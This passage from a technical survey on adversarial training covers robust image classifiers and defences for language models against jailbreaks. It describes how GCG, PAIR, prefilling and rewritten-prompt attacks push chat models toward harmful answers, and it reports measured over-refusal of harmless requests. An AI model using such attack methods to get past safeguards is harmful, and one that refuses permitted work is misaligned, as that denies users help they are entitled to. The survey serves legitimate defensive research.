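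Their results also suggest that the loss function matters less when there is more data. The choice between PGD-AT and TRADES and the use of weight averaging greatly affected AutoAttack accuracy without generated images. With a million generated images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. This is better evidence than comparing different pairs of losses across papers, though it covers only two losses and one amount of generated data.

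The fitted curve also has weaknesses. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they could not reproduce an important earlier result. They followed the 2021 set-up of Gowal and colleagues for a WRN-70-16 but got 59.92% under AutoAttack, where the original paper reports 63.58%. By their own formula, even a tenfold increase in compute would recover less than half of that gap, so small details of the training code can evidently matter more than a large change in compute.

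### AdvXL: cheap training on web images

ImageNet has far more real images, but they are larger, which makes each attack step much slower. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation with AdvXL, a method that splits training into two stages. They use it with vision transformers, which need less computation when an image has fewer patches.

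1. In the long first stage, shrink the images from 224 to 112 pixels on each side, which leaves a quarter of the patches, and attack them with a single PGD step.
2. In a short second stage, return to full-size images and use PGD-3.

Trained on ImageNet alone with full-size images in both stages, a base-size transformer reached 54.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Shrinking the images in the first stage lowered this to 52.5% but cut that stage's compute to a quarter. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled its compute without changing the result. The second stage is essential, because without it robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

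Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses a frozen text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to turn each caption into a vector. For each image, the image network learns to produce a vector close to that of the image's caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch, even when an attack has altered the image. The same encoder turns class names into vectors, which serve as the weights of the final classifier.

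The table shows what happened as the network, the data and the training run grew. Compute is relative to the first row:

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 294 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | None | 294 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | None | 294 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 294 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
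| Large | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

(ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are web collections of 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images.)

These results agree with the main lesson from CIFAR-10. Without extra data, going from the large network to the huge one more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 points of robustness, compared with a gain of 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. The large network on LAION-400M also beat the huge one on ImageNet-21K by 1.7 points with nearly the same compute, so the smaller network with more data was the better choice at that budget. More varied data helps even without longer training, since switching the large network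 to ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points.

The largest AdvXL model has about a billion weights and was trained on DataComp-1B. At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The best earlier model reached 59.6% under AutoAttack at the same budget. It had about 200 million weights and was trained only on ImageNet, with a twelfth of the compute. Wang and colleagues changed the network, the data and the compute together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 11.4-point gain.

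The best AdvXL models also had a brief extra training stage on larger images, 336 pixels wide. Testing one of the older models in the same comparison at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4%, so larger images may account for a point or two of the lead. AdvXL's billion web images may also include close matches to ImageNet's test images, which came from the web too.

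### The 2025 ImageNet result

Wu and colleagues reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet in 2025, using large amounts of generated data. This is half a point above AdvXL's score, but it doesn't show that their method is better, because AdvXL's score comes from 5,000 test images and has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. The abstract of the 2025 paper also omits the perturbation budget, model size and pre-training data, which are needed to compare the two methods. A smaller budget would make the score easier to reach, and pre-training on a billion real photographs would make it hard to attribute the score to the generated images.

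The more useful finding for someone training a model is that the training loss began to oscillate during scaling, and adversarial overfitting followed. Wu and colleagues propose strategies to reduce it. So although generated images eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, a large ImageNet run still needs early stopping.

### Other scaling results

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared existing vision models under random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. It found that ten times the data lowered the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2 points on average, while a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4. These results seem to favour larger networks over more data, but they are a poor guide to dividing compute for adversarial training because none of the attacks uses the model's gradient.

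*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) measures the compute needed for adversarial training, but in language models. Its text classifiers were built on Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same amount of text. The goal was to keep the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to add to a text, below 10%. The compute this took grew as model size to the power of 0.55 to 0.66, in estimates that left out one model size at a time. A model ten times larger would then need 3.5 to 4.6 times as much compute for adversarial training, although its original training took ten times as much.

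This looks more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 results, but it measures the compute needed to reach a fixed target, while the image scaling laws predict the best accuracy for a given amount of compute. Reaching the target also depended on the training attack, since models of every size missed it when trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

Repeating the 2024 grid with vision transformers would test the image laws directly. Some evidence suggests the constants would differ. The transformer that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. That is within two points of the 2024 record, which used six times as many, though a diffusion model also guided the transformer's training.

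## Checking that a trained model is robust

A robust accuracy counts the images that a particular attack failed to break, so adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. Evaluating a trained model means looking for the attacks that lower it most, starting with the ones that need least compute. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at the usual budget, the steps are:

1. Fix the threat model before training. This means choosing the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, which normally includes the weights and any step added after training.
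2. Set aside about 1,000 training images for choosing the checkpoint, β and every other setting. Remove near-duplicates of the test images from any extra data, and keep the test images for the final score.
3. Run PGD with restarts, for example 50 steps from ten random starting points, once with cross-entropy and once with the Carlini–Wagner loss. An image counts as robust only if every run fails on it. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the score, the attack needs more steps.
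4. Run AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.
5. Design an attack against whatever is unusual about the model.
6. Train the model at least twice more with different random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

AutoAttack comes late in the checks because it needs so much computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted about 5,070 forward and backward passes per image on a CIFAR-10 model with 51% robust accuracy, or 51 million for the whole test set. Training for 100 epochs with PGD-10 takes 110 million passes. PGD-50 with ten restarts needs at most 1,000 passes per image and is enough to expose many broken models.

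Step 5 has no fixed procedure, but a few approaches cover most cases. If the model contains an operation with a useless gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the model makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them. If the model was built by adding a module to an existing robust model, the attacker can create adversarial examples on the original and try them on the new version.

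Diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification, shows why this step matters. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, reports that early evaluations computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and sampled too few of its random choices. The apparent robustness collapsed once researchers corrected both mistakes.

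The number of seeds needed in step 6 depends on the size of the claimed gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and each of two methods is run three times, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of about 0.16 points. That is precise enough to support a claimed gain of 0.4 points but not one of 0.2.

### What each part of AutoAttack contributes

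AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, and each one works only on the images that are still classified correctly.

AutoAttack first runs APGD, a version of PGD, with the cross-entropy loss. The strength of ordinary PGD depends on a step size that the user has to choose, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. APGD avoids this by adjusting the step size automatically. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

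Cross-entropy remains a weak guide when the model is very confident. Suppose the logits are 20 for the true class, 5 for the strongest wrong class and 0 for a third. The true class's probability is then within 0.0000003 of 1, and the gradient is so small that rounding errors can decide its signs. AutoAttack therefore runs APGD again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

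Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example the loss is −15/20 = −0.75, and multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive when the model misclassifies the image. The standard version targets nine wrong classes in turn, because the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach.

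The FAB attack treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point, moves to the closest point on it, and repeats this while staying near the original image. Because it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, it can find adversarial examples that an attack searching at the edge of the perturbation budget misses.

Square Attack changes the pixel values in randomly placed squares and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. It uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it. One run may still be too weak. RobustBench lists a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients change abruptly. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of APGD lowered this to 7.40%.

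For most models, nobody knows how far AutoAttack's estimate is from the true robust accuracy. An exception on RobustBench is a small network trained so that a solver can verify its robustness. The solver proves a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so AutoAttack overestimates the true value by at most 0.4 points. The error may be larger for larger networks. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets cases where one part of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction.

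### Signs of gradient masking

Three results suggest that a model's gradients are misleading the attack:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one. To check, compare FGSM with PGD-50 at the same budget. PGD searches the same region with more steps, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs or another model's gradients, beats a white-box attack, which uses the model's own gradients. To check, run Square Attack separately and try adversarial examples made on a similar model.
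- Accuracy stays high as the budget grows. To check, repeat PGD at 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and 128/255. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no model can truly have more than 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A higher score means that the attack is failing.

One example of the black-box sign is a WRN-70-16 with an added neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Adding adversarial examples made on the original WRN-70-16 to the evaluation lowered the score to 64.20%, below the original model's 66.56%.

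Even models trained with standard methods need these checks. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which TRADES masked gradients at some combinations of batch size, β and learning rate. Another quick test is to multiply the logits by 10 before the attack, which showed that GAIRAT was less robust than it had appeared.

### Comparing methods fairly

The fairest way to compare two methods is to retrain the older one in the same code as the new one, with the same network, training images, number of weight updates, weight averaging and rule for choosing the checkpoint. Both methods should also get the same number of tuning runs. If the new method needs more compute per update, the older one should be trained an additional time with the same total compute as the new one. The FastAT Benchmark holds most of these conditions constant for single-step methods.

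Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint of each method shows whether early stopping alone would have given the same gain.

Some methods change several parts of training at once. TRADES, for example, differs from PGD-AT in both its loss and its attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant that attacks images as TRADES does but trains on them with PGD-AT's cross-entropy loss. Comparing this variant with PGD-AT isolates the effect of the attack.

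The IKL loss provides an example of how matching can remove a gain. On RobustBench, a WRN-28-10 trained with IKL and 20 million generated images scores 67.73% under AutoAttack. Its lead over TRADES depends on which TRADES model one chooses:

| TRADES model | Generated images | AutoAttack | IKL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, original 2019 model | None | 53.08% | 14.65 points |
| WRN-28-10, 2023 recipe | 1 million | 63.35% | 4.38 points |
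| WRN-28-10, 2023 recipe | 20 million | 67.31% | 0.42 points |

More than 14 of the 14.65 points came from changes that also help TRADES.

The IKL model's remaining lead of 0.42 points over the TRADES model amounts to 42 test images. The sampling error of that lead is about √n images, where n is the number of images on which exactly one of the two models is robust. The lead is more than twice this error, and so unlikely to be chance, only if n is below about 440, which anyone with both models can check. Comparing the losses themselves would still require several training runs with each.

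### The leaderboard and MeanSparse

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked its CIFAR-10 models by "best known robust accuracy", which accounts for both AutoAttack and adapted attacks. The WRN-94-16 from the 2024 scaling study came first, with 73.71%. MeanSparse had a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but came second because an adapted attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

MeanSparse modifies a trained model by replacing any internal feature value close to that feature's average with the average itself. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit while keeping the large ones that the model needs. It also makes the output constant near the average, so the gradient there is zero and an ordinary attack has no gradient to follow to move the feature out of that range. BPDA avoids this problem by ignoring the replacement in the backward pass.

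RobustBench lists such results for three models on the two CIFAR datasets:

| Trained model | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | APGD with BPDA, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, the adapted attack turned a gain of one or two points into a loss. This leaves no evidence of a gain on either dataset, but it doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes models less robust, because an attack designed with equal care for the original models might lower their scores too.

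Other leading scores, including the 2024 leader's, come from training. RaWRN-70-16, a WideResNet redesigned for robustness, scored 0.38 points higher than a plain WRN-70-16 trained on the same number of generated images.

MixedNUTS, in sixth place, is a more useful method to apply after training. It combines a robust WRN-70-16 with an ordinary ResNet-152 and has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The robust WRN-70-16 alone has 93.25% and 70.69%. MixedNUTS can therefore raise an existing robust model's clean accuracy by about two points, while lowering its robust accuracy by about one, without retraining it.

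On ImageNet, MeanSparse with a Swin-L (a vision transformer with about 200 million weights) leads Bunzel's list of RobustBench models, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80% clean accuracy. The previous best model scored 59.56% under AutoAttack. Bunzel lists only AutoAttack scores, so this 2.6-point gain still has to be checked with the test that MeanSparse failed on CIFAR. The leaderboard also understates what training has achieved on ImageNet, since AdvXL reached 71.0% with over a billion web images. All but one of the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel lists used no extra data.

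### Other budgets and other attacks

AutoAttack measures robustness at one budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if these changes are 3/255, 7/255 and 12/255 for three images, robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 2/255, 67% at 5/255 and 33% at 8/255.

Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks of this kind. They chose the combination using 17 robust models, repeatedly giving extra passes to whichever attack improved the results most per pass, and then tested it on another 13 models. They allowed up to 12,000 passes per image and tested each model on 1,000 images.

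At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the combination found nothing important that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. This is evidence that the AutoAttack scores of ordinary adversarially trained models are reliable, since nearly all of these models use the ℓ∞ norm.

AutoAttack missed more adversarial examples under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the total length of the perturbation. The new combination lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model. The smallest version, with 4,000 passes, already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, so extra compute doesn't explain the difference. Under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the combination lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.6 points on average.

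The combination can't replace AutoAttack, because all of its attacks rely on gradients, so gradient masking could defeat them all. It is more useful for comparing models across perturbation budgets. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 model from Gowal and colleagues scored 66.7%, about a point below newer models trained with IKL and the 2023 recipe. Scionis and colleagues also measured the area under each model's curve as a share of the best that any combination of the tested models could achieve. The older model scored 87.7% on this measure, while the newer ones scored 83.8% and 83.7%. Its clean accuracy is lower than theirs, so its advantage almost certainly lies at budgets above 8/255. Someone who expects larger perturbations might therefore prefer it.

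Robustness in one norm transfers unevenly to others. These CIFAR-10 results include two ResNet-18 models by the inventors of HAT:

| Model trained against | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ1 budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks, ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 attacks, ResNet-18 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| All three kinds of attack | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of them from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ model has trained only on images in which each value changes by at most 0.03, so its failure is not surprising. Training against all three norms gives more even results, but a fair test of that approach would need the same network and training recipe as the other two models.

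Attacks can also rotate, distort or recolour an image. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each model was scored on its worst result, accuracy was below random guessing. That outcome depends partly on the strengths tested, since any model fails against a strong enough attack. Even so, a model with good average accuracy across several attacks can still fail every time against one of them. A model meant for real use should be tested against at least one kind of attack that was not used in its training.

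Robustness to random noise is measured differently, as the share of random changes that leave the prediction correct. Across the 229 models in PRBench, adversarial training usually improved this share more than methods designed for random noise did, although those methods kept more clean accuracy. The specialised methods may therefore be better for someone who is worried about noisy cameras but not about attackers.

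### The clean accuracy given up

A report of a model's robust accuracy should also give its clean accuracy and the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. On ImageNet, Bunzel compared all 30 robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. The ordinary models' scores come from their original training recipes, even where newer recipes do better, so the full drop in accuracy may be larger.

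Bunzel reports an average gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, but this figure seems to contain an error. The top model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the ordinary network reached 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same score for a WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the top model's real gap is probably closer to six points. The average gap for the ten models with an exact match is 14.0 points, which avoids this problem but excludes most of the strongest models.

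### Agreement with people

The 2024 scaling study found that people misclassify some attacked images within the usual budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked whether robust models agree with people on images outside that budget. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently chose different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten judging each picture.

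Each model matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model (guessing would give 50%). The other participants' majority answer matched an individual's answer at least 85% of the time. The models did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way.

The design explains part of this result. The two models always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person, and the average over all four models had to be 50%. One model could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

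The results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because the pictures were not designed to make them disagree. These models matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a model's accuracy under PGD-100 and its agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

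These findings are consistent with the models' robust accuracy, because adversarial training controls predictions only close to the training images. A high AutoAttack score is therefore no evidence that a model will classify unusual images as people would. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training moves models closer to human judgement or further from it.

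## Adversarial training of language models

For an image classifier, a limit on pixel changes defines which inputs count as close to a training image. Text has no equivalent limit. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens. The number of changed tokens doesn't measure how different two texts are, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word is different.

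Most of this research also has a different goal, which is to stop jailbreaks. These are prompts that get a chat model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The usual image attack pushes the model away from the right answer, whereas a jailbreak attack pushes it towards a particular harmful one, and the prompt can take any form. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so training also has to keep the model useful.

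The leading models of 2026 remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. All three resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies could still succeed, and newer versions were not always more robust. These tests don't show how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training, and the evidence on training methods comes from much smaller open models.

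### R2D2: training on searched prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced both a standard set of harmful requests for testing and a training method, R2D2. Its loss has three terms:

- away: −ln(1 − P(harmful answer | attacked prompt))
- toward: −ln P(refusal | attacked prompt)
- utility: −ln P(normal answer | ordinary prompt)

The attack is GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tries many of them and keeps the best. One attacked prompt takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor (an A100), even for a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 therefore borrows an idea from Free adversarial training and keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts throughout the run. Each update works as follows:

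1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on these prompts and the utility loss on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Update the weights on the sum.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching for every prompt from scratch would have taken about 1,330.

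GCG succeeded against the resulting model, based on Mistral 7B, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, while Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

### CAT and CAPO: perturbing the embeddings

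A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models against ten-step attacks that moved each embedding by at most 5–10% of the average length of an embedding. The perturbed vectors generally match no real token, so nobody could type these attacks. The hope is that training against them also helps models resist attacks made of real text.

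Their first method, CAT, minimises

−ln P(refusal | x + δ) + ln P(harmful answer | x + δ) − ln P(normal answer | ordinary prompt)

The middle term replaces R2D2's away loss. Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful with that loss, possibly because of the length of the answers. If a harmful answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0008. R2D2's away loss is then almost zero and barely changes the weights. CAT's away loss pushes the same log-probability down over a thousand times harder. CAT's loss also has no lower limit, so CAT nearly switches off the away and toward terms beyond a cut-off.

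The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = ln[P(refusal | x + δ) / P₀(refusal | x)] − ln[P(harmful answer | x + δ) / P₀(harmful answer | x)]

P₀ is the original model, which sees the prompt without the attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The trained model under attack should then favour refusal over the harmful answer e² (about 7.4) times as strongly as the original model did without the attack. Going past the target raises the loss again, which limits how far the model drifts towards refusing everything. CAT has no such limit, and according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), it needs ordinary data to avoid refusing everything.

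In later tests, CAT lowered GCG's success rate on Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, from 85% to 5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 1.4 points. With CAPO, none of the three main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-Mini on 40 test requests. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but without adversarial perturbations gave no robustness.

CAT uses much less compute than R2D2, but the difference is easy to overstate. CAT takes 20 forward and backward passes per attacked example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate a 299-fold reduction over a whole run, but they assumed 2,000 R2D2 updates. With the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues report, the reduction would be about 75-fold. On a 7-billion-weight model, R2D2 used only about ten times as many GPU-hours as CAT. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which need less arithmetic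 than backward passes and probably run efficiently in large batches.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce, so this is weak evidence that one loss can substitute for the other.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why adversarial training on embeddings also protects against text attacks. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. Their upper bound on its error under input attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. The error itself may not fall with the bound, and the toy problem contains no refusals. The bound also depends on the singular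 values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six language models.

### Latent adversarial training: perturbing hidden activations

A perturbation can also be applied deeper in the network, where the model represents more abstract features. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the activations at four evenly spaced layers, but only at the prompt's token positions. Each layer had its own limit on the perturbation. The attacker minimised the toward and away losses with the two answers swapped, and the model then trained on the same losses with the answers in their original roles.

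For ordinary data, they first trained on UltraChat's answers. Later they switched to a KL penalty that keeps the new model's predictions on UltraChat close to the original's, which generally preserved performance better. The strongest version attacks the embeddings as well. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave these results:

| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Prefilling success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
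| None | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

(In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.)

Plain refusal training accounted for most of the reduction in the success of GCG and prefilling attacks. Adding perturbations helped most clearly against PAIR, whose success rate plain refusal training didn't reduce. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the latent attack, because the comparison doesn't include a Llama 3 model trained with embedding attacks alone. On Llama 2, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

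### MixAT: perturbing rewritten prompts

A small perturbation of a plain harmful request stays near that request, so training on it may not prepare the model for a complete rewrite. *MixAT* (2025) therefore also perturbs rewritten requests. In half of the batches, another language model first rephrases the harmful requests with one of 40 persuasion strategies, while the other half keep the original requests. Training perturbs the embeddings in all batches and applies the away, toward and utility losses.

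The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. AutoAttack counts images the same way. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests for detecting over-refusal.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (of 100) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
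| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 56.2% | 61.4 | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 50.2 | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 54.8% | 55.5 | 50.8% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 56.4% | 54.1 | 94.0% |
| CAT and rewritten prompts in separate batches | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 54.2 | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 55.8% | 54.3 | 74.0% |
| MixAT with 10% GCG prompts | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 55.9% | 54.6 | 56.4% |

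Training on either embedding attacks or rewritten prompts alone leaves most requests open to at least one attack, while training on both leaves far fewer open. Combining the two in the same example seems better than alternating between them, mainly because the model answers more harmless requests. The difference in robustness is only three requests out of 40.

MixAT also cost less to train than CAT, about $11 against $20, but it made 300 updates to CAT's 760. Each MixAT update took 50% longer than a CAT update. Adding GCG prompts lengthened training from about two hours to 16 on one newer GPU.

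The trade-off is less favourable on Llama-3-8B. MixAT reduced the "any attack" rate from 90% to 25%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98% to 40% and the MT-Bench score from 73 to 56. The published latent-training version of the same model was less robust, with an "any attack" rate of 40%, but answered 64% of harmless requests. The better choice depends on how much harm a needless refusal does.

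Developers can adjust the trade-off between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT trains a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and keeps the original weights fixed, so multiplying the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model part of the way back toward the original. On Zephyr-7B, values from 0.5 to 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Trying a few values takes far less compute than retraining with different loss weights.

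### Short suffixes in training, longer ones in attacks

GCG usually adds its tokens as a suffix to the request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to search for. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked whether adversarial training needs suffixes as long as the attacker's.

Their theory uses the same kind of simplified transformer, with an attacker who perturbs extra examples at the end of the prompt. The part of the error bound that depends on suffix length is proportional to

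(attack length)² / (training length)⁴

so doubling the length in training offsets an attack four times as long. To test this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they trained with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with up to 120. Their loss has a toward term and a utility term but no away term.

Adversarial training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks of every tested length by at least 30%. Training Vicuna-7B this way took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. The models became less useful, but judges still preferred their answers to those of an older OpenAI model about half the time or more.

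For GCG, attack success rose with the ratio √(attack length) / (training length) on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations support the general idea but not the square root in particular, since other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length could fit as well. The benefit of longer training suffixes didn't extend to PAIR, which adds no suffix. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

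### Over-refusal and its signs

R2D2 hardly changed Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, yet the model answered only a third of the harmless requests in XSTest. Xhonneux and colleagues found two reasons why the usual benchmarks miss this. MMLU normally runs without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, and the model refuses mainly when that formatting is present. The harmful requests in training were also nearly all commands, so the model partly learned to refuse commands regardless of their content. It refused a command to tell a story but agreed to a polite request for one, and it also complied with harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

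An easy test can also hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones, but the published version of that model answered 63.6% of XSTest in the *MixAT* tests.

The signs to look for are therefore refusals that depend on politeness, a sharp drop in benchmark scores when the chat template is on, and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The obvious remedy for the last is to add such harmless requests to the utility data, as long as the test set contains different ones.

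Refusals can also be reduced without retraining. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses, tokens that would begin a real answer are still among its likely choices. Its method raises or lowers the probability of refusal tokens as the model writes. On average, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones.

### Weak evaluation and its signs

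Attack success depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 40% against R2D2. *MixAT* tested the published models and found the reverse ranking, with 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Each study used 40 requests, which gives a sampling error of up to eight points, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the reversal. *MixAT* left out requests for copyrighted text, and the attack settings may also have differed.

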